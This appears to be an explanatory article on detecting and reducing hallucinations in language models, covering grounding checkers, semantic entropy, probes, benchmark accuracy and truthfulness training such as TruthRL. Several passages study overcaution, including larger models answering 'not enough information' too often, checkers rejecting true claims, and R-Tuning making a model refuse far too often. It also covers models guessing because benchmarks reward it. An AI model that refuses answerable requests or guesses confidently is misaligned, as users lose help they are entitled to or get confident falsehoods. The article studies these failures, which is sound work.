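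Blocking the whole answer would also withhold the correct figure of €400, which a rewrite would keep. *InFi-Check* (Bai, Si and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker trained to return the relevant evidence, the type of error and a corrected sentence. But a rewrite is also generated text, so it can contain new errors. The system in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations through Domain-Grounded Tiered Retrieval* (Haque, Mehdi and colleagues, 2026) therefore checks the rewritten answer too. It searches trusted sources first and then the open web. If neither yields an answer that passes the check, it returns an apology instead of a guess.

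The least intrusive option is to add a source. A link to the ministry's notice beside "1 April" would let the man find the mistake himself, if he followed it.

### Checkers that read a supplied document

Most checkers test whether a claim is supported, not whether it is true. They differ mainly in what they compare the claim with.

A grounding checker compares the model's output with a document that the operator supplies. Like IBM's groundedness check, it will pass an error copied from that document. It can also reject a true claim. Do Rosario and Atef (2026) explain in *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* that the standard benchmark for these checkers counts a true claim as unsupported if the document does not back it. A grounding checker should therefore reject claim 4 even if the new limit does apply to couples.

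MiniCheck, released in 2024, showed that a small model could do this job about as well as GPT-4, then one of the strongest models available, at 1/400 of the cost. Its developers trained the small model on artificial examples of supported and unsupported claims written by GPT-4. Bai and colleagues made their training examples by corrupting accurate sentences. They swapped names, reversed causes and effects, and changed "the company forecast growth" to "the company grew". Vectara's grounding checker, HHEM, scores a text from 0 to 1 by how well the source supports it. vLLM's checker labels individual words. If a database returns 1887–1889 for the construction of the Eiffel Tower and the chatbot answers "1950", the checker flags only the date.

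In 2026 several companies released decision models, which choose from a fixed list of answers and attach a probability to each, without writing text. A checker needs only "supported" or "not supported", so using a language model to write a verdict is wasteful. Do Rosario and Atef compared a decision model called Jev with GPT-6 Astra, a leading OpenAI model. Checking 1,000 claims cost $0.048 with Jev and $8.93 with GPT-6 Astra. Their overall accuracy was similar, but they made different errors.

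Accepting Jev's verdict when its probabilities showed it was confident, and sending the other claims to GPT-6 Astra, cut the cost to $2.92 per 1,000 claims with no measurable loss of accuracy. But choosing the same share of claims to send at random worked just as well, so Jev's confidence added little.

Hobbs and Hinson combine two decision models with a larger general-purpose model. Their system consults the larger model unless both decision models confidently find a claim supported, and it counts a contradiction only when two of the three agree. In their test, it still consulted the larger model for about 80% of claims.

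### Checkers that search for evidence

A chatbot often answers without a source document. FActScore, from 2023, established the method of splitting a long answer into small facts and reporting the share that a reliable source such as Wikipedia supports. SAFE, from 2024, had a language model look up each fact on the web. Both were designed for model evaluation, where speed matters less than in a live conversation.

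Checking each fact separately repeats many searches. Zheng and colleagues counted about 36 searches per answer for FActScore and 107 for SAFE, many of which returned the same pages. Their own checker needs about three because it groups related claims and shares the evidence among them. It also skips the search when it is already confident about every claim in a group. This is a reasonable way to reduce searching, but if the checker picked up "1 April" from the same misprint as the chatbot, it may also be confident in the wrong date.

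A search can also find the misprint itself, perhaps copied onto ten other websites. Ten pages with one origin are no better evidence than one page, but a checker that counts pages would treat them as strong support.

### Asking the model again

Consistency methods need no outside evidence. They have the model answer the same question several times and look for disagreement, on the theory that guesses vary more than well-grounded answers. SelfCheckGPT (2023) tests whether the extra answers support or contradict each sentence of the original answer.

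Simple comparison of wording would treat "1 April" and "It starts on the first of April" as disagreement. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, instead group answers by meaning. Two answers belong to the same group if each implies the other. Semantic entropy then measures how widely the answers spread across groups. In the version that needs only the text of the answers, which *HalluScan* (2026) sets out, the formula is

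H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ,

where pₖ is the share of answers in group k. Suppose the chatbot answers ten times, giving 1 April five times, 1 July three times and 1 October twice. Then

H = −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2) ≈ 1.03.

Ten answers with the same meaning would score 0, and ten different dates would score ln 10, or about 2.30. The system warns the user or declines to answer when the score exceeds a threshold the operator chooses.

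The method can group answers incorrectly. One model was asked when a television service had launched, and gave the full date in some answers and only the year in others. The method put these in separate groups and wrongly classified the model as uncertain.

The more serious limit, as Farquhar and colleagues emphasise, is that a model can be consistently wrong. They designed semantic entropy to catch only arbitrary errors, which change from one attempt to the next. If the chatbot learned the date from a misprint or an old announcement, or its operator told it to lie, it may answer "1 April" ten times and score 0. Even a guess can score 0 if one answer is much more likely than the rest.

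### Reading the model's activations

While a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a simple classifier that uses them to predict whether an answer is wrong. Researchers fit it to activations from questions whose answers they can already mark as right or wrong. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) also describes probes that estimate semantic entropy directly, without generating ten answers.

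Probes depend heavily on the questions used to fit them. Farquhar and colleagues tested one against their own method, and it did worse on questions from a different dataset. In *OpenHalDet*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) compared 16 detectors and found that access to a model's internals raised the best achievable performance but did not reliably improve results. The benefits office could not use a probe if it rented its model through an API that returned only text.

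### Checking against formal rules

Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks, generally available since 2025, compare a chatbot's answers with logical rules. The customer uploads a policy document, and a language model translates it into rules for the customer to review. When the chatbot produces an answer, a language model translates it into the same logical terms. A solver, a program that applies rules of logic, then works out whether the answer is consistent with the policy rules.

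One rule might be that a single person qualifies if he earns no more than €400 a week. If the chatbot tells a single man earning €420 that he qualifies, the solver can prove that the answer breaks the rule. Machine-checked proofs in mathematics use the same principle. But the proof is reliable only if the translations are accurate. If the language model turned "up to €400" into "less than €400", even a solver with flawless logic would wrongly reject the answer that a man earning exactly €400 qualifies.

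### Cost, delay and products

At the prices Do Rosario and Atef measured, checking the four claims about housing benefit would cost about 0.02 cents with Jev and 3.6 cents with GPT-6 Astra. Searching costs much more. *VEX-Bench* (2026) estimates that it costs over 20 cents for an AI agent with web search to check an article that a cheap model wrote for about 0.1 cents. Each search costs 2.5 cents, and searches make up about two-thirds of the cost of checking on average. At that price, SAFE's 107 searches would cost about $2.70 per answer and the three searches in *EAVer* about 8 cents, though the answers in those tests were much longer than three sentences.

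Delay varies just as widely. vLLM reports that its checker typically adds 76 milliseconds and rarely more than 162, compared with 2 to 5 seconds for using GPT-4 as a judge. In benchmarks in *General Decision Models* (2026), Jev took about 1.2 seconds, while seven other decision models took roughly 6 to 92 seconds. *PeopleSearchBench* (2026), which tests people-search tools, not chatbots, took about 50 seconds of web searching to verify the results of one query.

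These delays affect what a checker can do. Chatbots usually display an answer while still generating it, so a checker that might block or rewrite the answer has to hold it back until the check is finished. A flag can arrive later, but by then the man may have read the date and closed the window.

Most commercial guardrails are grounding checkers, probably because business customers already have documents to check against. Vectara offers HHEM with its retrieval service. Amazon sells a grounding check alongside its Automated Reasoning checks, and Microsoft sells one that can also rewrite unsupported text. TypeSafe, the company behind Jev, sells access to a general decision model that customers can use as a checker. Hobbs and Hinson founded the company that sells GauntletScore, which can also search the web and public records.

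Developers' accuracy claims deserve some caution. Amazon has advertised "up to 99%" accuracy for its Automated Reasoning checks, but that figure is a maximum, and accuracy may be lower on an ordinary customer's documents. In a post about its checker, vLLM promises to catch hallucinations "before your users do", but also reports that the model that flags unsupported words misses nearly half of them when used alone, and that a third of its flags are false alarms. A second model reviews only the flagged words, so it can remove false alarms but cannot catch anything the first model missed.

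## How often are these checkers right?

Developers often test checkers on data they choose themselves, which makes the results hard to compare. Grounding checkers, however, have a shared benchmark, LLM-AggreFact. Its test set contains 29,320 claims from 11 datasets. Each claim comes with a document and a human label for whether the document supports it. The claims come from news and meeting summaries, answers to questions, Wikipedia sentences and other text.

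About 78% of the claims are supported, so a program that approved everything would be right 78% of the time. The benchmark therefore uses balanced accuracy, which averages the share of unsupported claims a checker catches and the share of supported claims it passes. Approving everything scores 50%, and so does guessing. The overall score is the average of the scores on the 11 datasets, so the smallest dataset, with 358 claims, counts as much as the largest, with 16,371.

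In November 2026 the best systems scored about 79.5%. Hobbs and Hinson measured 79.51% for GauntletScore, the three-model system their company sells. The best published score was 79.45%, for the decision model nimble-v4-max. The margin of error is about one point either way, so the two are effectively tied.

To make their result credible, Hobbs and Hinson froze the system before the test, ran every claim once and released all the verdicts, so anyone can recompute the score. But they keep the prompts and the identities of the three models secret, so nobody else can rerun the test. The benchmark's labels are public, so any model on the leaderboard may have been trained on them.

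### From 60% to 90%

GauntletScore's average combines results ranging from 60% on ExpertQA, a set of answers to questions from experts, to 91% on REVEAL, which tests steps in chains of reasoning. The six systems with the highest published averages scored 59% to 61% on ExpertQA and 89% to 92% on REVEAL. Since such different systems all score poorly on ExpertQA, the difficulty probably comes from its claims, documents or labels. One of GauntletScore's components, a commercial decision model that Hobbs and Hinson call Reader A, caught 51% of the unsupported claims in ExpertQA and wrongly flagged 30% of the supported ones.

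Reader A scored 80% on documents under 200 words and 75% on those of 800 words or more, but the kind of error can matter more than length. One dataset pairs news articles with summaries of several sentences, most of them accurate apart from a detail such as a wrong time or two sides swapped. Reader A caught 21 of the 57 unsupported summaries, while GauntletScore, which checks each sentence separately, caught 33. But GauntletScore was too strict on the Wikipedia claims, where it passed 71% of the supported ones and Reader A passed 88%. In a sample of its mistakes there, GauntletScore had often rejected a fair paraphrase or failed to confirm a claim because a trivial detail was missing.

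*What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?* (2026) also found that errors vary with the subject. On LLM-AggreFact, the most common problem was lexical overlap bias, in which words shared by the claim and the document mislead the checker. On a set of scientific claims, 41% of the errors came from excessive caution, where the checker rejected a claim unless the document stated every part of it. So a business has to test a checker on its own documents to know how well it will work on them.

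LLM-AggreFact also supplies the document, whereas many checkers have to find their own evidence. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) built a Japanese benchmark that can test both situations. They took 85 questions about misleading information that had circulated on social media, collected answers from 11 language models, and split the answers into 1,913 claims. Human annotators checked each claim against web pages from approved sources, which cost about $7.50 per claim. The six models tested as checkers did worse when they had to find the relevant passage in a longer source or several sources.

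All six checkers also did worse on claims that directly answered the question than on side details. One question was whether calling an ambulance in Japan is free, and a chatbot wrongly replied that there is normally a fee. That error matters more than one about what the hospital charges afterwards. Only a quarter of the claims were direct answers, so a checker can do badly on them and still get a respectable overall score.

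### What a flag is worth

Balanced accuracy gives supported and unsupported claims equal weight, but in practice one kind may be much commoner. Reader A and Reader B, another decision model in GauntletScore, each passed about 89% of supported claims and caught about 67% of unsupported ones. Suppose a checker with those rates reads 1,000 claims, of which 50 are unsupported:

- It catches 67% of the 50 unsupported claims, which is about 34, and misses the other 16.
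- It wrongly flags 11% of the 950 supported claims, which is about 105.

Only about 24% of the checker's roughly 139 flags are right. The flags are still informative, because only 5% of all claims, and about 2% of those that pass, are unsupported. But an operator who deletes every flagged claim will delete about three supported claims for each unsupported one.

For whole answers the false alarms add up. Take an answer with 20 claims, all supported. If the checker's errors are independent, the chance that it flags at least one of them is

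1 − 0.89²⁰ ≈ 0.90.

Errors are probably not fully independent, since one confusing document could cause several, which would lower the figure. Answers are also often shorter. Those Niwa and colleagues collected averaged about 11 claims, which would give 72%. Either way, an operator that blocks an answer whenever one claim fails will block most of its good long answers.

A better checker might catch 90% of unsupported claims and wrongly flag 5% of supported ones. Its balanced accuracy would be 92.5%, higher than GauntletScore or any of the six leading published systems achieved on any of the 11 datasets. The table shows the results for both checkers when 50 or 200 of the 1,000 claims are unsupported.

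| Checker | Unsupported claims | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 67%, wrongly flags 11% | 50 | 34 | 16 | 105 | 24% |
| Catches 67%, wrongly flags 11% | 200 | 134 | 66 | 88 | 60% |
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 5% | 50 | 45 | 5 | 48 | 49% |
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 5% | 200 | 180 | 20 | 40 | 82% |

When 50 claims in 1,000 are unsupported, about half of even the better checker's flags are wrong, and it would flag 64% of the fully supported 20-claim answers. The ordinary checker's flags are right more often when errors are common, and a rate of 200 in 1,000 is plausible for difficult questions. In the Japanese benchmark, 21% of the claims that annotators could settle were false, though all the questions were about topics that had already misled people. As a chatbot becomes more accurate, false alarms make up a larger share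 of the flags on its answers.

A checker with higher balanced accuracy can still have less reliable flags. This happens with real claims in RAGTruth, the largest dataset in LLM-AggreFact, because only 7.8% of them are unsupported. GauntletScore's balanced accuracy there is 88%, and Reader A's is 86%. But the published rates imply that GauntletScore wrongly flagged about 2,280 supported claims and Reader A about 1,100, so about 34% of GauntletScore's flags were right, compared with 48% of Reader A's. GauntletScore missed fewer unsupported claims, about 117 compared with Reader A's 268.

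Whether false alarms or missed errors matter more depends on the harm each would do. Hobbs and Hinson point out that false alarms waste experts' time and teach people to ignore the checker. A missed error in a drug dose could be much worse. Do Rosario and Atef also measure how often a checker approves unsupported claims, because two checkers with the same accuracy can differ on this. A buyer should ask for the rates of false alarms and missed errors, and for an estimate of how often its own chatbot is wrong.

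### Are the human labels right?

Some apparent false alarms may be real errors that the human labellers missed. Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, using two older sets of news summaries, QAGS-C and SummEval. They asked GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash to find unsupported passages and explain their verdicts. Where the two models and the original label did not all agree, two of the researchers reviewed the summary. They did this for all 41 disputed summaries in QAGS-C and the first 100 of 242 in SummEval.

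When both models disagreed with the original label, the reviewers overruled the label in about 71% of cases in QAGS-C and 87% in SummEval. With the revised labels, Gemini's accuracy on QAGS-C rose from 88% to 96% and GPT-5 Mini's from 86% to 90%. On SummEval, the estimated gains were about four points for Gemini and two for GPT-5 Mini.

However, the design favours the models. The reviewers read the models' explanations before deciding, and a fluent explanation can persuade people even when it is wrong. If the reviewers could not agree, the label was settled by a vote in which each of the two models had a vote. Nobody rechecked the summaries on which the models and the original label agreed, so any error that all three had missed stayed hidden. The gains are therefore better read as an upper estimate of how much the old labels understated the models' accuracy.

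Other work also found mistakes in the labels. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) identified ambiguous and wrong labels in several benchmarks, including two datasets in LLM-AggreFact. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) rechecked a set of summaries that people had already annotated. A language model suggested as many further errors as it could, and the researchers judged each suggestion. The number of recorded errors rose 31%, from 1,627 to 2,131.

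If the labellers in the example of 1,000 claims had missed errors at the same rate, about 66 claims would be unsupported instead of 50. If the first checker caught two-thirds of the extra ones, about 10 of its 105 false alarms would turn out to be correct flags. The share of its flags that are right would rise from 24% to 32%, but most would still be wrong.

### Several models or one larger model

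An operator with more money to spend on checking could use a larger model, ask the same model several times, or divide the work among several models. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) compared these options on 300 claims that professional fact-checkers had already investigated. For each claim, all the systems received the same evidence, mixed with passages about other claims, and none could search for more. The possible verdicts were supported, refuted, not enough information, and conflicting evidence. A system that always gave the same verdict would be right on at most 105 of the 300 claims.

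| System | Correct verdicts out of 300 |
|---|---|
| One small model (Qwen 3.5, 9 billion parameters) | 186 |
| One larger model of the same family (27 billion) | 156 |
| One larger model of another family (Gemma 4, 31 billion) | 157 |
| The small model asked five times, with a majority vote | 196 |
| The small model in several roles, alone | 164 |
| The small model, with the several-role system able to overrule it | 195 |

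The larger models did worse because they answered "not enough information" too often. The 27-billion-parameter Qwen model gave that answer for 151 claims, and the small one for 93. When the larger model did decide, it was right 81% of the time, compared with 75% for the small one. One claim named two men who had thrown bacon at a mosque and received eight months in jail. The evidence described the crime and the sentence but did not name the men. The small model accepted the claim, as the human annotators had, while both larger models in the table answered "not enough information".

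That reading is defensible and followed the instructions, which asked for evidence of the whole claim. Pavlíček and colleagues had developed those instructions with the small model, and other instructions might have reversed the ranking. They also ran all the models in compressed form with step-by-step reasoning turned off. The result is a good reason to test a larger model before paying for it, but it does not show that smaller models make better checkers.

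In the several-role system, two copies of the model proposed quotations for or against the claim, and ordinary software confirmed that the quotations were genuine. Another copy, the auditor, judged what each quotation established without being told which side it was meant to help. Software then worked out the verdict. On its own, the system did badly because it abstained on 132 claims. When it overruled the single model only on claims where it had reached a verdict, it corrected 16 wrong verdicts and made 7 right ones wrong. The majority vote got almost the same number of claims right with similar resources. Reordering the passages changed whether the answer was right for about 8% of claims, so a gain of three points is modest.

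Models from different companies did not make independent errors, either. The larger Qwen model and Google's Gemma were both wrong on 124 claims. They gave the same wrong verdict on 115 of those, so a vote between them would have corrected few of these mistakes.

Pavlíček and colleagues also removed the relevant evidence and left only the passages about other claims. The small model still reached a verdict on 43 of the 300 claims, and the larger Qwen model on 21. Many of those verdicts were correct, perhaps because the models relied on their training or because a passage happened to be useful. But the several-role system once rejected the claim that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals, citing a genuine quotation about a prank website called React 365.

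### Mistakes in peer reviews

Experts who review scientific papers before publication sometimes misstate what a paper contains. *PremiseCheck* (Song, Yan and colleagues, 2026) collected 9,267 review comments on 217 papers, along with experts' judgments of the comments. Only 4.8% of the comments in language processing and 2.5% of those in the natural sciences contained a factual error. One reviewer complained that a method had been tested only on a model that is not publicly available, though the paper pointed to an appendix with results from a public one.

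Song and colleagues used AUROC to measure how well a checker ranks comments. AUROC is the chance that the checker rates a randomly chosen wrong comment as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct one, so guessing scores 50 out of 100. GPT-5.5, a strong general-purpose model, was given the whole paper and scored between 63 and 68, depending on the field. Jev, the decision model, scored 50 on the language-processing comments.

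Jev did much better when another model first spelled out what each comment assumed. For example, "Did the authors test other models?" assumes that the paper reports no such test, and a decision model can check that assumption against the paper. When GPT-5.5 wrote out the assumptions and Jev checked them, the score on language-processing comments rose to 63. That is about what GPT-5.5 scored alone, at a quarter of the cost, but it is still a weak result. Experts made the errors in these reviews after reading the paper, and the evidence against an error can be anywhere in it.

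Lin, Yao and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test in *HalluPeer*, inserting errors into human-written reviews. Four existing checkers, including Vectara's, were right on 51% or 52% of whole reviews, barely better than guessing. GPT-5.2 was right on 58%. A smaller model, Qwen3-32B, reached 90% after training on examples of this kind, and 96% of its flags were right.

Real reviews were harder to check. Lin and colleagues examined 1,161 of them by hand and found 20 with genuine errors. A version of their trained model caught all 20, but it also flagged 22% of the reviews without errors, or about 250 false alarms, so only about 7% of its flags were right. Its true catch rate could also be below 100%, since a checker that catches 86% of errors would still have about a 5% chance of catching all 20.

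Some false alarms occurred because reviewers had quoted exaggerated claims from the papers, and the checker flagged these as if they were the reviewers' own. A conference could use such a tool to reduce the number of reviews that a person has to reread from 1,161 to about 270, but it would be a poor basis for rejecting reviews automatically.

### Invented citations

Citations ought to be easier to check, because databases record which papers exist. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested checkers on genuine references and on 14 kinds of faulty ones, such as invented papers, swapped author lists and titles with a word or two changed. Most of the faulty references were artificial, though some came from published papers.

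They estimate that about 2% of references in real submissions are faulty. The next table applies each checker's rates on their main public test set to 1,000 references, 20 of them faulty.

| Checker | Faulty references caught | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 | 49 | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18 | 158 | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 18 | 688 | 3% |
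| Two-stage system | 20 | 36 | 35% |

The three language models worked from memory. Giving a model access to databases raised its catch rate but could also cause more false alarms. With a lookup tool, Sonnet 4.6 caught 99% of the faulty references but wrongly flagged 43% of the genuine ones. This happened because the model tended to flag a reference as soon as one database had no record of it, and no database covers every paper.

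The two-stage system avoids much of this. A rule-based program first looks up each reference, settles the clear cases, and passes only the uncertain ones to Sonnet 4.6. Kim and colleagues developed the program alongside the benchmark, so they treat its score as an upper limit on how well it would do elsewhere. Even at that limit, nearly two-thirds of its flags would be false alarms.

The ranking also depends on what counts as an invented citation. A strict checker will flag a real paper cited with the wrong conference name, but many people would call that a careless mistake. When Kim and colleagues counted flags on such references as false accusations, the rule-based program ranked above the two-stage system. In 2026, ICLR, a major machine-learning conference, used an automated checker and rejected papers with confirmed fabrications, but it also reported a significant rate of false alarms.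 Kim and colleagues recommend that a person review every flag, because each is an accusation against a named author.

### Judging claims without evidence

A checker can also try to judge a claim using only what a language model learned in training. An influential early attempt used a probe, a classifier that reads a model's activations. In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) assembled 6,084 simple statements on six topics, such as "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". They trained the probe on five topics and tested it on the sixth, so that it could not succeed by learning facts about the test topic. On sets split evenly between true and false statements, its average accuracy was 71% to 83%, depending on the language model. Asking one of the models directly, with a few worked examples, gave at most 56% accuracy on any topic.

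Those statements were short and unambiguous, and half of them were false. If a probe were right 83% of the time about both true and false claims, and only 50 of 1,000 claims were false, it would flag about 42 false claims and 160 true ones.

Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking Without Retrieval*, ran a much broader test, with nine datasets, 18 methods and three small language models. The claims included obscure facts, statements from long answers and text in 25 languages. Using the same ranking measure as the study of review comments, on which guessing scores 50, they obtained these averages:

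- Azaria and Mitchell's probe: 68.0
- Asking the small models for a verdict: 72.0
- INTRA, a new probe that combines activations from several layers of the model: 73.3
- Asking the small models after giving them five search results: 77.5
- Asking GPT-4.1, a much larger model, without search: 84.0

These scores are not percentages of correct verdicts, so 68.0 does not mean that the older probe was less accurate than in 2023. Within the new test, the choice of model mattered more than the choice of probe. INTRA scored just over one point higher than simply asking the small models, and GPT-4.1 scored 12 points higher. GPT-4.1 beat the small models even when they had search results, presumably because it had learned more of the relevant facts and was better at judging claims.

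Several probes also did well on one kind of claim and badly on others. One method averaged 73.3 with Microsoft's Phi-4-mini but 58.7 with a Mistral model. Vazhentsev and colleagues suspect that some probes looked good in earlier papers because researchers had designed and tested them on the same few sets of simple statements. INTRA was more consistent across datasets and took about a twentieth of the computing time of the search-based method. An operator who can read the model's activations could therefore use INTRA to choose which claims to look up with little computation.

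## How is a model trained to be truthful and calibrated?

A checker can withhold a guess only after the model has made it. Honesty training tries to stop the model from guessing, so it has to start from why models guess. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open-weight model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in the autumn.

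Kalai and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, blame both stages of training for guesses like these. Pretraining would produce them even if every sentence in the training text were true. Post-training leaves many of them in place because developers grade models in a way that rewards guessing.

### Why pretraining produces guesses

The argument connects generating valid text with judging whether a text is valid. It divides all the plausible texts of some kind into a set V of valid texts and a set E of errors, of sizes |V| and |E|. The training text comes only from V. The model's error rate, err, is the chance that it generates a text in E.

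The same model can also serve as a judge. Half the texts in the judge's test are valid, drawn as often as they occur in the training distribution, and half are errors picked at random from E. The judge accepts a text if the model would generate it with a probability above 1/|E|, and otherwise rejects it. If m is the judge's misclassification rate, meaning the share of the test it gets wrong, then

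err ≥ 2m − |V|/|E| − δ.

The last term, δ, measures a narrower kind of miscalibration than usual. It is the gap between how often the model generates texts that the judge accepts and how often those texts occur in the training distribution. Pretraining keeps δ small. If the model generated accepted texts too rarely, raising all their probabilities by the same factor would improve its predictions of the training text, and the training algorithm would tend to make that adjustment.

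The proof considers the judge's two kinds of mistake:

- **Accepting an error.** Each error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model generates an accepted one with a probability above 1/|E|. It therefore adds at least twice as much to the model's error rate as to the judge's.
- **Rejecting valid texts.** If these make up a share r of the test, they make up 2r of the training distribution. A calibrated model must then put about 2r of its probability on rejected texts. The valid ones can take at most 1/|E| each, or |V|/|E| in total, so the rest goes to errors.

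Suppose the training text never mentions a certain woman's birthday, and the model always answers with a date. One date is right and 364 are wrong, so |V| = 1 and |E| = 364. With nothing to go on, the model gives each date a probability of 1/365. That is just below 1/364, so the judge rejects every date, including the right one, and gets half the test wrong. It accepts nothing, so δ is 0. The bound is

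err ≥ 2 × 0.5 − 1/364 − 0 ≈ 99.7%,

and the model's actual error rate, 364/365, is also about 99.7%.

Most models' training data includes some birthdays. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthday facts in that data appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The idea goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of observations that had occurred only once to estimate the chance that the next one would be new. If many birthdays appear only once, many others are probably missing from the data, and users will ask about those too.

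This result assumes that the facts follow no pattern, so that knowing one person's birthday doesn't help predict another's. It also leaves out some small correction terms. It fits the observation that models rarely get capital cities wrong, since those appear repeatedly in the training text. It explains invented references less well, because most publications appear in several places. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

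The bound implies that a calibrated model that generates few errors must also be a good judge of validity, so judging is no harder than generating valid text. But the judge in the birthday example does no better than chance, because the model has no information about the date, whether it is generating or judging. A checker has to look the date up. The judge's test is also easier than a checker's real work, because the test uses random errors, while a checker mostly sees the errors a model is most likely to make, such as "1 April".

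The bound also doesn't make hallucination inevitable. A model that always replies "I don't know" makes no errors, although it imitates the training text very poorly and has a large δ. Post-training can move a model somewhat toward this behavior.

### A score that makes guessing a bad bet

Most tests discourage abstaining. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for it, while the tenth gave very little. If a right answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0, a guess with even a 1% chance of being right scores better on average than abstaining. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, accuracy alone ranks OpenAI's o4-mini above GPT-5-mini, because o4-mini got 20.6% right and GPT-5-mini got 16.0%. But o4-mini got 76.8% wrong, while GPT-5-mini got 20.8% wrong and abstained on the rest.

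The remedy is to penalise wrong answers. Choose a threshold t, the confidence below which the model ought to abstain. A right answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). A model that is right with probability p can then expect

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

from answering. This is positive when p is above t and negative when p is below it.

With t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. At a confidence of 0.6, answering scores 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 on average, so the model should abstain. At 0.9, answering scores 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6, so the model should answer. Even a penalty of 1 (t = 0.5) reverses the order of the two OpenAI models. Per 100 questions, GPT-5-mini would score about −5 and o4-mini about −56.

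C. K. Chow published this rule for pattern recognition in 1970. Kalai and colleagues add that the test question should state the penalty, so that a model can guess when guessing is harmless and abstain when it isn't. They tried this on four models with a simple safeguard, in which the model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. The safeguard lowered GPT-5's score from 0.49 to 0.42 on ordinary accuracy, but raised it from 0.18 to 0.30 when the question stated a penalty of 1. The other three models' scores moved in the same directions. At stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four models without the safeguard would have scored higher by never answering.

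### What the developers' written standards ask for

Someone still has to choose t, and the right value depends on the use. Kalai and colleagues point out that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the weight limit of a lift. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, says only that a correct answer is better than no answer, which is better than a wrong one. Penalties of 1 and 9 both fit that ranking, but a model should answer at 51% confidence under the first and wait for 90% under the second.

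Anthropic's constitution, the equivalent document for its Claude models, asks Claude to assert only what it believes to be true and to express neither more nor less confidence than it has. It rules out even white lies. In the terms of *Truthful AI*, this is a standard of honesty because it compares Claude's statements with its beliefs.

The training methods in the rest of this section compare statements with an answer key, which is a different standard from Anthropic's. A chatbot that repeats the newspaper's misprinted "1 April" meets Anthropic's standard but loses marks if the key has 1 July. One that happens to guess 1 July earns full marks. Over thousands of questions, the penalties for wrong guesses outweigh the marks from lucky ones, provided that the penalties are large enough and the key is right.

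### Teaching a model to say "I don't know"

R-Tuning, published in 2024, was an early method. The developer finds questions the model can't answer, changes the correct reply to "I don't know", and trains the model to reproduce the revised answers. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested a version in which the model first answers each training question 256 times. If all 256 answers are wrong, the developer labels the question "I don't know".

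R-Tuning can make a model decline to answer far too often. Wei and colleagues applied it to Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, and averaged the results over four sets of factual questions with no documents to consult. Before training, the model got 22.7% right and 61.4% wrong. R-Tuning cut the wrong answers to 11.3%, but it also cut the right answers by more than half, to 9.8%.

Their own method, TruthRL, which they presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, uses rewards instead of labels. The model answers the same question several times, and a grader compares each attempt with the known answer. A right answer earns 1, abstaining 0 and a wrong answer −1, which is the rule above with t = 0.5. The training algorithm, GRPO, then makes attempts that scored above the group's average more likely and those that scored below it less likely.

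The middle value matters because GRPO learns only from reward differences within a group of attempts at the same question. If one attempt abstains and another is wrong, a two-way reward gives both −1, so neither is reinforced over the other. If abstaining earns 0 instead, it becomes more likely. In a group with one abstention and one right answer, abstaining scores below average and becomes less likely. The same reward can therefore encourage abstention on hard questions and discourage it on easy ones, without anyone labelling questions by difficulty.

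The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B on CRAG, a benchmark of factual questions, with retrieved documents to consult.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Imitating correct answers | 50.7% | 49.3% | 0% |
| R-Tuning | 48.4% | 33.1% | 18.5% |
| Two-way reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| TruthRL | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

Compared with the two-way reward, TruthRL halved errors and lowered accuracy by less than four points. On Qwen without documents, it also did better than R-Tuning, answering 18.6% of questions correctly and 12.9% incorrectly. It was less successful on MuSiQue, whose questions require the model to combine several facts. Both models still gave more wrong answers than right ones on MuSiQue, with or without documents, so they would have scored higher under TruthRL's own scoring by answering none of the questions.

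### Rewarding honest confidence

Abstaining is a crude way to express doubt. The benefit claimant might prefer "1 April, but I'm only 60% sure", and an operator could then decide whether 60% is enough. To train a model to answer this way, a developer needs a reward that is highest, on average, when the model reports its true confidence.

The Brier penalty, which weather forecasters have used since 1950, does that. If the model reports confidence q, the penalty is (1 − q)² when the answer is right and q² when it is wrong. For an answer that is right with probability p, the expected penalty is

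p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The second term does not depend on q, and the first is smallest when q = p. If the true chance is 0.6, the average penalty is 0.24 for reporting 0.6, 0.33 for reporting 0.9, and 0.40 for reporting 1. Squaring is essential because if the penalty were just the distance between q and the outcome, the model would do best to report 1 even when the true chance is 0.6.

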